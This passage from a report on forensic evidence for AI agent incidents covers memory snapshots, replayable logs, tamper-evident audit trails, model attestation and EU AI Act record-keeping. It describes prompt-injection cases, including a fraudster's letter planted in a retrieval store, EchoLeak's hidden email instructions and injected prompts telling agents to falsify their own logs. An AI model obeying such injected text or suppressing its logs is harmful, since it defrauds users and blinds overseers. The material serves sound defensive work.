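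Both problems are smaller if the service copies the cache as it grows. Tarragon sends each addition to storage while the connections between machines are idle, and its developers measured no significant slowdown. *Concordia* (Gan, Gao and Ding, 2026) describes a program that stays on the GPU and copies only what has changed, and only a small part of the KV cache changes at a time. These systems suggest that an operator could preserve request state continuously if it had a reason to pay for the storage.

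Operators have little reason to keep request state after a crash, because they can recompute it from the text. Nvidia's Dynamo software takes a snapshot of each replica before it receives any traffic, so the snapshot contains no user data. If the replica fails, Dynamo restores the snapshot and runs the interrupted requests again. In one cluster of 918 GPUs, Saereesitthipitak and colleagues counted 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks, or about 46 a day. A restart can therefore erase evidence of an incident without anyone trying to hide it. Two replicas may also have contributed to one answer, and an investigator would need the service's logs to find out.

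*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to what an investigator needs. Ant Group built it to lend idle GPUs to low-priority work. When the GPUs' usual model needs them again, ModelLess pauses the low-priority requests, saves their KV cache and their position in the sequence of random numbers, and resumes them later. In a four-hour test on a machine with eight GPUs, returning the GPUs took a few seconds each time.

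A checkpoint like this, made just before the invoice assistant chose between "hold" and "pay", would let an investigator continue the original request instead of starting a new one. The continuation would match Tuesday's run exactly only if the service also used deterministic code. Shi and colleagues report that, without it, resumed requests can differ because of rounding. ModelLess never pauses a request that a user is waiting for, so an operator would have to extend the method to live requests. The operator would also have to trigger it before the payment, when nothing has gone wrong yet.

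### Protected memory and other people's conversations

Some processors and accelerators can run a model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. Companies use these environments to keep their weights and their customers' data from whoever owns the hardware. Depending on the design, the chip either encrypts the memory with a key that never leaves the chip or blocks outside reads, so an investigator who tries to copy the memory gets unreadable data or nothing.

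Oygenblik and colleagues list these environments as a limitation of AiP, but say it would work normally on a copy of the protected memory. The obvious way to get that copy is to run the copying program inside the protected area, which the operator would have to allow for when setting up the service.

With an unprotected accelerator, the problem is the opposite: the investigator can read too much. At the earlier figure of 330 kilobytes per token, a cache of 300 gigabytes holds about 900,000 tokens. If the employee's request took up 10,000 of them, about 99 per cent of the copied cache would belong to other requests, and whoever holds the copy could reconstruct those conversations too.

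An investigator could in principle copy only the employee's part, because serving software divides the cache into blocks, often called pages, and keeps a table in main memory of which request is using which pages. ModelLess needs such records to save and restore individual requests. An investigator who copies the entire GPU memory without the table can't easily separate the employee's data from everyone else's.

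The table can also cause errors. Suppose it lists page 812 as part of the employee's request when the investigator copies it. The request then finishes, and the software gives page 812 to another customer before the investigator copies the page itself. The other customer's text now appears in the evidence as the employee's, even though both copies are accurate, because they were made at different times.

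### What makes the parts of a copy consistent

Memory forensics has dealt with this kind of error for years. Vömel and Freiling (2012), in *Correctness, Atomicity, and Integrity*, formalised three criteria for a good copy of memory:

- *Correctness.* The copy contains exactly the values that were in memory when the tool read them.
- *Atomicity.* The copy shows no signs of other activity that went on during the copying.
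- *Integrity.* The values did not change between the moment when the investigator decided to make the copy and the moment when the tool read them.

In *Evaluating atomicity, and integrity of correct memory acquisition methods*, Gruhn and Freiling (2016) illustrate the difference between atomicity and integrity with a memory of four regions. Each region contains a counter that starts at zero when copying begins and goes up by one with every clock tick. A perfect copy contains (0, 0, 0, 0).

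A copy containing (42, 42, 42, 42) has perfect atomicity, because all four values existed at the same time, but poor integrity, because the whole copy is 42 ticks late. This can happen when an operator takes an hour to approve a pause and then freezes everything. A copy containing (0, 0, 40, 0) has better integrity, since the average delay is only ten ticks, but worse atomicity, because one region was copied 40 ticks after the others. An investigator might get this second copy by saving most of the evidence at once and then waiting for the password to the last database.

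Vömel and Freiling based atomicity on cause and effect. If a copy contains an effect, it must also contain the cause. Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling call this requirement causal consistency in *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing*. A copy may contain a cause without its effect, because the effect may not have happened yet.

For example, a program might store the address of region B in region A and then write a message in region B. If the tool copies A before the first step and B after the second, the copy contains the message but no address leading to it. An examiner who follows the addresses might never find the message, or might not know which program it belonged to.

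Ottmann and colleagues also define a stricter standard, which they call quasi-instantaneous consistency. Let *s*(*r*) be the copied value of region *r*, and *m*(*r*, *t*) the value that was in the region at time *t*. The copy meets the standard if there is some time *t* such that

*s*(*r*) = *m*(*r*, *t*) for every region *r*

Copying can take any length of time, provided that the result is the same as if the tool had copied everything at one instant. Causal consistency is a weaker requirement. If two unrelated programs each change a value, one after the other, a copy with the first program's old value and the second program's new value is causally consistent, even though those two values never existed at the same time.

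### How often ordinary memory copies fail

In *Causal Inconsistencies are Normal in Windows Memory Dumps (too)*, Rzepka, Ottmann and colleagues measured how often copies of a running computer's memory are inconsistent. They used WinPmem, a common copying tool, to copy the memory of a Windows 10 virtual machine with eight gigabytes of memory. They made 180 copies at three levels of activity, and later another 60 with a busier test program.

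Their first test relied on a duplicate record in Windows. For each program, Windows keeps a tree of the memory areas that the program is using and a separate count of the entries in the tree. If the count and the tree disagree, the tool copied them at different moments. The researchers discarded one copy as corrupted, and all 179 others contained disagreements:

| Activity | Typical copying time | Average number of disagreements per copy |
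|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.0 minutes | 122 |
| Middle | 2.5 minutes | 334 |
| Highest | 3.1 minutes | 963 |

In the second test, a small program continuously changed its own data and recorded which change caused which. With one, two or four threads (tasks running in parallel), 129 of 178 usable copies contained at least one effect without its cause. With eight threads, all 59 usable copies did. By contrast, the researchers found no disagreements between count and tree in five copies they made while the virtual machine was paused.

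Rzepka and colleagues counted the inconsistencies but did not test how many of them would mislead an examiner. Most of the mismatches between count and tree were in Windows background programs that an investigator might never look at. A copy of an AI server's memory is likely to be less consistent, however, because the server has more memory and more programs changing it. Huang and colleagues' test servers each had a terabyte of main memory, which would take more than four hours to copy at the speed of the Windows experiment, although modern hardware should be faster.

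AiP's procedure has a gap of this kind because it copies main memory before GPU memory. The gap did no harm in the tests, even while the networks were training, probably because training changed the weights without moving them, so the addresses in main memory stayed valid. The procedure would be much less reliable for a KV cache, whose pages can pass from one customer to another between the two copies.

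### The case of the missing document

Inconsistency can also arise between whole systems. Suppose the operator of the invoice assistant becomes suspicious on Tuesday and starts collecting evidence while the assistant is still working. In this version of the case, the fraudster's letter reaches the assistant through its retrieval store.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:00:00 | The operator copies the retrieval store, which is at version 911 |
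| 15:00:20 | The fraudster's letter enters the store as document 4817, and the store moves to version 912 |
| 15:00:35 | The assistant retrieves document 4817 and changes the bank details, and the software logs both actions |
| 15:01:00 | The operator copies the agent's log |

The operator copied the store a minute too early, so on Friday the investigator finds that the log cites a document that is not in the copy. Unless the operator also recorded when it made the two copies, the investigator can't tell from them whether this is the cause, or whether someone deleted the document to hide the fraud, someone forged the log entry, or the model invented the document number.

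The operator could copy the log first and the store second. The store copy might then contain letters that do not appear in the log, which is harmless because a cause can be present without its effect. The usual advice to collect evidence in order of volatility does not guarantee this order, since the ranking for AI systems places the retrieval store ahead of the agent's tool records. Copying the log first also fails if somebody deletes the letter before the operator copies the store.

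Copy-on-write solves the problem by capturing the whole system as it was when copying started. After that point, a program can change an item only once the old version has been saved. The copy is therefore quasi-instantaneous by the definition above. On a single machine, a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can do this by temporarily blocking changes to memory.

The store and the log may be on different machines, so the operator would have to start both copies at the same moment. If it started both at 15:00:00, the copies would fit together, but neither would contain the letter or any mention of it. They would miss the fraud, so the operator should make another pair later.

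Version numbers work even when the copies start at different times. If each log entry records which version of the store the assistant searched, the investigator can see that the log refers to version 912 and the copy of the store is version 911. The copy is too old, so the missing letter is no longer a sign of tampering. If the store keeps its old versions, the investigator can ask for version 912 and read the letter, even if somebody has since deleted it.

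Ottmann and colleagues propose a general form of this check, using what computer scientists call vector clocks. Each part *i* of the system keeps a list *C*<sub>i</sub> of counters, with one for itself and one for every other part. Its own counter goes up with every event, and the others show the latest state of each part that has influenced it. A set of copies is causally consistent if, for every part *i*,

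*C*<sub>i</sub>[*i*] = max<sub>j</sub> *C*<sub>j</sub>[*i*]

In words, if one part's copy depends on a state of another part, the copy of that other part must have been taken at that state or later. In the invoice case, the store's number is 911 in its own copy but 912 in the log's copy, so the check fails.

Full vector clocks take up a lot of memory, so Ottmann and colleagues suggest using timestamps instead on a machine with a single clock. Timestamps are less reliable across several machines, whose clocks may disagree by more than the time an agent takes to act. Most AI services would probably only need to record version numbers for the few parts that matter most, such as the weights, the instructions, the retrieval store and the agent's memory.

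### Whether anyone can image a running machine

Some practitioners argue that a running computer can be sampled but not imaged, because its memory changes constantly and unpredictably. A copy made over several minutes therefore does not match any state the machine was ever in. On this view, examiners should judge the copy as a statistician judges a sample, by asking whether it leads to the same conclusion on the disputed point as the complete system would have.

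The copied parts of a running system can fit together if somebody can pause the machine. Gruhn and Freiling tested 12 tools and methods, and those that suspended the program or the virtual machine achieved perfect atomicity and integrity, while those that copied all of memory as Windows kept running did not. Copy-on-write gives the same result as a pause without stopping the machine for long, and Huang and colleagues have shown that it can work on a GPU.

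The argument is stronger for a large AI service. An operator might pause one replica for a minute, but it can't pause the bank, the supplier database or the fraudster. The operator would also have to stop dozens of GPUs at the same point in their work while customers waited. Ottmann and colleagues note that solid-state drives have become increasingly active devices, so even disks can no longer simply be treated as stopped systems.

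The sampling view also helps investigators decide what an imperfect copy can prove. If a copy of the assistant's memory contains the fraudster's letter, the letter was in memory, because delays in copying do not create text. The copy is weaker evidence that the letter belonged to the employee's request, since that depends on the page table and the page coming from the same moment. A copy without the letter is even weaker evidence that the letter was absent from memory, because it could have moved from a region the tool had not yet reached to one it had already copied.

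## Can records made before an incident replace a copy made after it?

A model's answer depends on its weights, the text it received, the sampling settings and the serving stack. If a service records the last three and a hash of the weights as it answers, an investigator has much less need for a live copy of the accelerator's memory, because the preserved model can recompute the KV cache from the recorded text. Somebody still has to keep the weight files that match the hash, because the record can't replace them.

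### What a replayable record contains

A full record of one response from the invoice assistant would include:

| Part of the record | What to store | What it could settle about Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Every token the model received, in order | Whether the fraudster's email and any instruction to hold payments were in the context |
| Model | Hashes of the weights, any adapter and the vocabulary file | Which files to load for a replay |
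| Software and hardware | Versions of the serving program and its libraries, type and number of accelerators, number format, batch dimensions | How the service rounded its calculations |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-*p* and similar settings, seed, position in the random sequence | Which random draw came before "pay" |
| Output | Every token, with its probability and those of the likeliest alternatives | Whether "pay" had a 3 per cent chance |
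| Retrieval | Identifier, version and hash of each document, version of the store | Whether anyone has changed a document since |
| Tools | Each call, with its arguments, result and times | What the assistant asked the bank to do, and the bank's reply |
| Filters and routing | Which server answered, which filters ran, what each decided | Whether a filter that should have stopped the payment was working |

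The service should store token numbers as well as readable text, because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, and each split gives the model a different input.

The seed also lets an investigator tell an unlucky draw from a server fault, which was not possible with ordinary replays. The investigator uses it to repeat Tuesday's draw on a healthy machine. If the result is "pay" again, the draw fell within the 3 per cent, and no fault is needed to explain the payment. If the result is "hold", something went wrong when the server picked the token. A fault that always forced "pay" would show up in this test about 97 times in 100.

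*EigenAI* (2026) tested how exactly a run can be repeated on matching hardware. In the system it describes, operators issue a receipt containing the seed and the rules for choosing tokens. The researchers ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with H100 GPUs and computed a hash from the prompt, scores and tokens of each run. The hashes matched across all 10,000 runs. On an A100, the scores differed by about one part in ten million, enough to change the hash, so a checker needs the same type of GPU.

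A checker doesn't have to repeat the whole session. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) describes supplying the text up to a chosen token and regenerating only that token, or everything after it. In the invoice case, the investigator could start at the word "pay".

### How much space the record takes

Suppose an agent calls the model 200 times in one session. The context starts at 10,000 tokens, and each call adds 300 tokens written by the model and 700 returned by tools. The session ends with 210,000 tokens, 60,000 of them written by the model.

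| Stored item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All the tokens, stored once | 210,000 × 4 bytes | 0.84 MB |
| Each output token and 20 alternatives, with probabilities | 60,000 × 21 × 8 bytes | 10.1 MB |
| Fingerprints of the model's internal calculations | 60,000 × 20 bytes | 1.2 MB |
| Settings, hashes, routing and filter decisions | 200 × 2,000 bytes | 0.4 MB |
| Total | | About 12.5 MB |

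The KV cache at the end of the same session would take about 69 gigabytes, at the earlier figure of 330 kilobytes per token. Recording the probability of every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 would take 18 gigabytes, so it makes sense to keep only the most likely alternatives.

The calculation assumes that the service stores each token once. Storing the whole context again for every call would take 21.9 million tokens, or about 88 megabytes. Storing each token once is unsafe if the software removes or rewrites earlier text, as Claude Code did in early 2026 because of a bug. To guard against this, the service can also store a hash of the full context at each call, so that an investigator who rebuilds the context can check that it matches. At 32 bytes a hash, 200 calls need only 6.4 kilobytes.

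The fingerprints in the table are the compressed internal samples described earlier. They usually take up 5 to 20 bytes per token, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues. They are most useful for short answers, because detecting weights reduced to 4 bits took about 300 tokens with the seed check but only two to four with fingerprints. A forger could still make the fingerprints match.

At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing one session costs 0.025 cents a month. A service with a million such sessions a day would pay about $7,500 a month to keep the last 30 days. Sessions with images cost more to store, since 200 screenshots of 500 kilobytes each would add 100 megabytes. Keeping the weights is also expensive if they change often. A service that released a new 140-gigabyte version every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer updates, would add about 245 terabytes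 a year.

### Why recorded tool results do not replay the world

During a replay, the investigator's software can intercept each tool call and return the recorded result instead of contacting the bank. This works as long as the model makes the same calls. If the model looks up a different supplier, the record contains no result for that call. The problem is worse in experiments that remove the fraudster's email, because those experiments test whether the model acts differently without it.

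The record also contains only what the tool returned. Suppose the bank made the payment, but its reply got lost and the assistant received an error. The assistant might then try again and pay twice. A replay with the recorded error could reproduce the second attempt, but only the bank's records would show that the first had succeeded.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan ask developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They add that screenshots of an agent's browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

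### What incident researchers want kept

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into three groups:

- *Activity logs* contain the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and the code that assembles prompts, with times and identifiers.
- *System documentation and access* covers training methods, a log of changes for each version, the exact version involved, and runtime details such as the temperature and seed. Developers should also be ready to give investigators access to the same version in the same environment.
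- *Tool information* covers what the agent did or tried to do with each tool, what came back, any errors, and how the agent got access, for instance with the user's password or an account it created itself.

Keeping evidence and publishing it can be separate decisions. A developer could include a redacted log in an incident report and keep the complete one for investigators who ask for it.

Ezell and colleagues show the difference this makes with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Public advisories were detailed enough to identify weak filtering and a malicious email as contributing factors, but not to show whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as untrusted and obeyed anyway. The researchers say a more rigorous diagnosis would need the logged email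 and prompts, the model's reasoning, and the change log for Copilot's defences.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, extend this work to attacks on agents, using contributions from 23 experts. Their additions matter most when the cause lies outside the session in which the harm occurred:

- *Memory reads and writes.* These would show when a false note about a supplier entered the assistant's memory.
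- *Delegation.* The record should show which person or agent started the task, and whose permissions the agent used at each step.
- *Trust boundaries.* The record should show which sources the system treated as trusted. An email from a stranger should not carry the same authority as an instruction from the employee.
- *Autonomy.* Designers may intend a person to approve each payment, while the person in practice lets the agent run alone. The researchers want both the intended and the actual arrangement recorded.
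- *Messages between agents.* Every component can work as designed and the combination can still cause harm.

They also warn that raw events may be hard to interpret. A log might show where on a web page an agent clicked, but not that it clicked "approve", which the investigator needs to know.

Pustozerova and colleagues' table of elements has no entry for the seed or the type of accelerator, so it would not be enough for an exact replay. Ezell and colleagues include seeds but say less about memory and delegation. An operator would need both lists plus the serving details. Pustozerova and colleagues call their scheme preliminary and leave open how to collect and store so much information efficiently.

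### What ordinary logs leave out

Most operators start with logging software designed to show whether a service is fast and working. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for such measurements. An April 2026 version of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that logging tools should not record a model's instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user switches this on. Recording tool call arguments, tool call results and retrieved documents is also optional.

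With the default settings, Tuesday's log could show that the assistant called a particular model at 15:00, that the input was 12,400 tokens long, and that a tool for sending payments ran. It would identify the model by name, not by hash, and would not show the email, the amount or the account number. Even with retrieval logging switched on, the standard specifies only each document's identifier and relevance score, so the log might not show which version of the document the assistant found.

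Records from filters may also lack the text of prompts and responses. NVIDIA's software for putting safety checks around a model has a separate setting for recording that text, with a warning about personal data.

Even a log with all the text may not match what the model received, because software shortens the context when a session gets too long, a step called compaction. *Building an internal agent* notes that even a context window of 1,047,576 tokens can run out of space. *Compaction*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for a testing tool, lists several methods. With the automatic setting, the tool first tries the model provider's own method and falls back on a summary written by a model. An investigator who knows only the setting can't tell which method produced the context the model received.

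Some compacted contexts are unreadable. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a service that shortens a full context and returns a version that includes an encrypted item carrying forward earlier information and reasoning. The company calls this item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The customer can send it back with the next request but can't check whether it preserved an instruction to hold payments. To keep a readable record, the customer has to save the full context before each compaction, and even then won't know what information the model still had afterwards.

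### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and an investigator would want to read it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, as of November 2026, explains that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but the newest models return no reasoning text by default. The full reasoning comes back only in encrypted form, so that the customer can include it in the next request. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, reports finding a 600-character encrypted block with no text in his own session logs.

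OpenAI similarly gives users only a summary of the model's reasoning, according to *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Its API can also return encrypted reasoning and token probabilities, but the customer has to ask for them in the original request. A customer who didn't ask cannot get them after an incident.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further obstacle to replaying multi-step sessions. For some models and accounts, the service returns an error if encrypted reasoning is sent back with any change to the instructions, tools or messages that originally preceded it. Anthropic introduced this check to stop others from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, but it also obstructs an investigator who wants to remove only the fraudster's email. The investigator can drop the affected reasoning, but then the experiment changes both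 the email and the reasoning.

On four models, including Claude Fable 5.2, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. If an outside investigator sends the transcript from another account, the service drops the reasoning and answers without reporting an error. The replayed model would then have less information than the assistant had on Tuesday, and the investigator might not notice. Sending the transcript from the original customer's account avoids this problem.

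Even full access to the reasoning would not establish why the model paid. Ezell and colleagues want the reasoning kept because it can contain false assumptions or explicit plans, but they caution that it does not always reflect what produced the action. An investigator should use it to find explanations worth testing. A summary is even weaker evidence because a second model has filtered the reasoning.

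### A file read that left no entry

A log can also be incomplete because of a fault nobody has noticed. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Normally, when Copilot summarises a file, the log shows which file it used. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he reports that when he asked Copilot not to link to the file, it still summarised the file, but the log entry for it was missing.

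An employee about to leave for a competitor could have used the flaw to read documents unnoticed. It could also be triggered by accident, which is how Korman found it. Microsoft told him it had rated the flaw "important" and would finish the fix on 17 August. It did not issue a public vulnerability number, and told him it did not plan to notify customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

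Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), published on 22 August, confirms the fix with an independent test. Its writer asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, and the audit record still listed the files. The test came too late to reproduce the original gap. The main evidence for that gap is Korman's account, Bargury's earlier disclosure and Microsoft's change to the product.

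For Copilot activity before 18 August 2025, an investigator can't treat a missing log entry as proof that nobody read a file. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot logging needs no extra configuration once an organisation has enabled auditing, so customers had little reason to test it. An operator can check for missing entries by having the assistant open a harmless file in several ways and confirming that each attempt appears in the log.

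### Showing that nobody has changed a log

Agents may also try to tamper with logs, as those that broke into Hugging Face did. Fortuna, in *When the AI lies to its own logs*, points out that if an agent can write to its own log, an attacker can inject a prompt telling it to suppress or falsify entries. Separate software that the agent can't control should therefore do the logging, for example by recording every tool call on its way to the tool.

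That leaves the people who run the service, who can edit the log afterwards. A common way to make such edits detectable is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

*h*<sub>n</sub> = H(*h*<sub>n−1</sub>, *r*<sub>n</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>n</sub> is the *n*th record and H is the hash function. If somebody alters record 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

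An operator who controls the whole log could alter record 500 and recompute the rest. To limit this, the operator regularly gives the latest hash to someone else, such as the customer or a timestamping service. If this happens every hour on the hour, the operator could still rewrite the record of a payment made just after 15:00, but only until 16:00. After that, the recomputed chain would no longer match the hash the other party holds.

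Such a log is tamper-evident, meaning that anyone with the outside hash can detect a change, although nothing physically prevents one. The chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it, or whether the software left entries out. Copilot's audit log could have passed this test during the months when file names were missing. To find omissions, an investigator has to compare the log with records that somebody else keeps, such as the bank's list of payments.

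Pustozerova and colleagues want the full context kept in tamper-proof storage, because malicious text may be in it only briefly. They also warn that an attacker who knows what a system records can design an attack that leaves no trace in those records. They consider protecting large volumes of data against tampering at a reasonable cost to be an open research problem.

### Linking an answer to a model

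A tamper-evident log can preserve a false statement about which model answered. Version attestation is meant to address this by verifiably linking an output to the model that produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want the link to also cover the configuration, retrieval state and serving context. They call attestation a missing forensic primitive, meaning a basic capability that other methods need, because an outside investigator usually can't tell whether the provider has changed the model since the incident.

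The simplest such record is a signed receipt. With each answer, the operator sends the customer hashes of the weights, settings and context, signed with a key that only the operator has. The operator can't later claim that it used a different version. The receipt doesn't prove that the named weights produced the answer, since the operator could sign the hash of an expensive model while running a cheaper one.

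An investigator who has the weights can test the receipt by scoring the answer with them, using the seed if the operator recorded it. A good match rules out many substitutions. It rules out an answer that the operator prepared afterwards only if the customer received the receipt at the time and the operator could not choose the seed.

Protected hardware can also help establish which model ran. Some chips can measure the software loaded into a trusted execution environment and sign the result with a key built into the chip. If that software also checks the hash of the weights, the customer doesn't have to rely on the operator to say which model ran. The customer must still trust the chip's manufacturer, and the signature covers only what happened inside the protected area, so a retrieval system on another machine could still have supplied a forged document.

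In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them, but generating one is far too slow for routine use. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues cite a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

An operator who wants version attestation today mostly has to build it, though some of the parts are available. The method of Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues works with vLLM, which already lets users set a seed, and *EigenAI*'s receipts record a seed. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI now have their own repository, but TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for managing AI models, reported in August 2026 that they still had development status and no official release. Pustozerova and colleagues found no standard for reporting security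 incidents involving agents.

### The case against keeping everything

A complete record of the invoice assistant would include employees' questions, suppliers' bank details and emails from people who never agreed to talk to an AI system. Most of it would never help an investigation. OpenTelemetry leaves out message text by default because it is often sensitive and large, and the staff who monitor a service's performance may have no right to read its users' conversations.

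The stored records are also a target for theft. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues against putting prompts in a general audit log, since an attacker who took over one administrator's account could read them all. Pustozerova and colleagues describe the risk that someone attacks a company to trigger a mandatory incident report and then learns its secrets from the report. Their list of what to log includes authentication tokens, but a log of working tokens would give a thief the same access as the agent. Logging a hash of each token instead would let an investigator identify the token without being able to use it.

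Fuller logs can also create legal risk for a company. Office 365 for IT Pros relays the law firm Redgrave's point that if records show Copilot opened certain files while answering a question, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files, even if Copilot only accessed them briefly during a search.

Some customers have contracts that rule out any data retention. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* explains that under such a contract, the company does not store the data after returning the response. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest limiting who can have these contracts. That might reduce misuse, but it doesn't help someone harmed by a customer who qualifies.

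Storage cost is the weakest of these objections, at least for text, given the arithmetic above. The privacy and security objections are serious, but they apply mainly to keeping readable records for a long time where many people can access them. Four measures reduce the risk.

The first is to keep complete logs for a short time and retain them longer when something goes wrong, as Ezell and colleagues recommend. This works if somebody notices the problem before the logs are deleted. Fortuna reports that relevant data often expires after seven to 30 days. The invoice fraud came to light within three days, but the financial advice assistant in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example misled clients for several weeks, so its earliest logs may have been deleted before anyone noticed.

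Sealed storage can let operators keep records longer with less exposure. OpenTelemetry recommends that operators handling sensitive data keep the text in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a reference to it in the ordinary log. The operator could also encrypt each record and require two people, such as a security officer and a privacy officer, to approve its release.

A zero-retention customer can keep the text. The provider would sign a hash of each exchange, return the signed hash with the answer, and then delete everything. If a dispute arose, the customer could produce the text and anyone could check it against the signature. The hash should include a long random number that the customer stores with the text, because otherwise someone could guess a short message by hashing likely candidates. Encrypted reasoning already divides the evidence similarly. The customer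 holds the data and the provider holds the key, so an investigator needs help from both.

Operators can also choose which records to keep based on what the agent is doing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem. A service could also apply a narrower rule, keeping the full record of any session in which the assistant changed a supplier's bank details and letting other records expire on the normal schedule.

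## What do law, courts and AI companies require to be kept?

An operator can usually decide which records of an AI service to keep. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 limits that choice by requiring some systems to produce logs before anything goes wrong. Elsewhere, a duty to keep evidence usually begins only when someone expects a lawsuit, and the most volatile evidence is gone by then.

### Logs and documents under the AI Act

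The Act's main record-keeping duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. The *provider* develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the *deployer* uses it in its work.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | For how long |
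|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation and quality records | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |

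An assistant that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act, because paying suppliers isn't among the listed uses. If so, the Act did not require anyone to log Tuesday's payment. The same model would be high-risk if a company used it to choose between job applicants.

Even for a high-risk system, the required log could contain little. Article 12, reproduced with definitions in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires a log of events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and letting the deployer monitor its operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could therefore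 re-examine a face that the system matched to the wrong person, but the minimum log need not include the picture of someone the system failed to recognise.

For other systems, the Act lets the provider decide what the logs contain. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents. It doesn't mention seeds or hashes of the weights either. A provider might try to comply with a log of times and event names that leaves out the text the model received. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, recommends logging only what the three purposes require and replacing people's names with codes where possible. This advice is cautious about privacy, but a log that follows it may not support a replay.

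Six months is much longer than many AI companies keep logs by default. It would have been more than enough in the invoice case, but Pustozerova and colleagues worry that it may be too short for attacks that build up gradually. The six-month minimum applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, according to the text of Article 19 published by the Future of Life Institute. Banks and other financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

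The words "under its control" leave a gap when several companies run parts of one system. Suppose a software company sells a recruitment tool that sends each application to another company's language model. The software company is the provider, but the model supplier has the routing records and batch dimensions. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier will give. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the Act so that breaching this duty can lead to a fine. The agreement could sensibly require serving records, though the Act does not list them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* notes that no standard procedure exists for making a model provider disclose evidence, so without such a term the investigator depends on the supplier's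 goodwill.

Article 18's ten-year retention period applies to documents. The technical documentation describes the system's design, software versions, training data, tests and changes over its life, but it does not have to include the weights. Nine years after a system's launch, a regulator could still read how the provider tested a model it had since deleted.

### Would a routine rollback break the rule on altering a system?

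Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) lists the harms that count: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The harm can be indirect. In one example from the draft guidance, an AI system analyses a patient's results wrongly and a doctor's later decision injures the patient.

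Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Article 73 does not require a provider to report a successful attack that causes none of these harms. A prompt injection that a bank blocked at the last moment could reveal as much about an agent as one that succeeded, but the provider could keep it private.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days if somebody died and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a critical infrastructure failure. The first report may be incomplete. According to the appliedAI Institute, a deployer that discovers an incident tells the provider first and then the authorities, and takes on the provider's reporting duties if it can't reach the provider.

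Paragraph 6 is the part of the European Commission's *Article 73* closest to a forensic rule. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before it can "perform any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes.

Companies often roll back to an earlier version within hours of an incident. There are good arguments that the wording allows this. The ban covers investigations, while a rollback meant to protect customers is corrective action, which the same paragraph requires without delay. The provider also only has to inform the authorities, not wait for permission. And if it keeps the withdrawn version and its settings intact, the rollback may not affect later evaluation.

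But a rollback is often an experiment as well. Engineers undo a recent change partly to see whether the bad behaviour stops, which looks like an investigation that alters the system. Latham & Watkins' summary of the draft guidance is also broader than the Act's own wording. In that summary, the provider must not alter the system *during* the investigation without informing the authorities if the change could affect later analysis. On that reading, calling the rollback a corrective measure would not exempt it. Freshfields, another law firm, quotes the Act's narrower wording.

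Paragraph 6 deals with what happens after the provider has reported a serious incident. It does not clearly cover a provider that rolls back on the first evening, before recognising that a serious incident has occurred, although the same evidence is lost.

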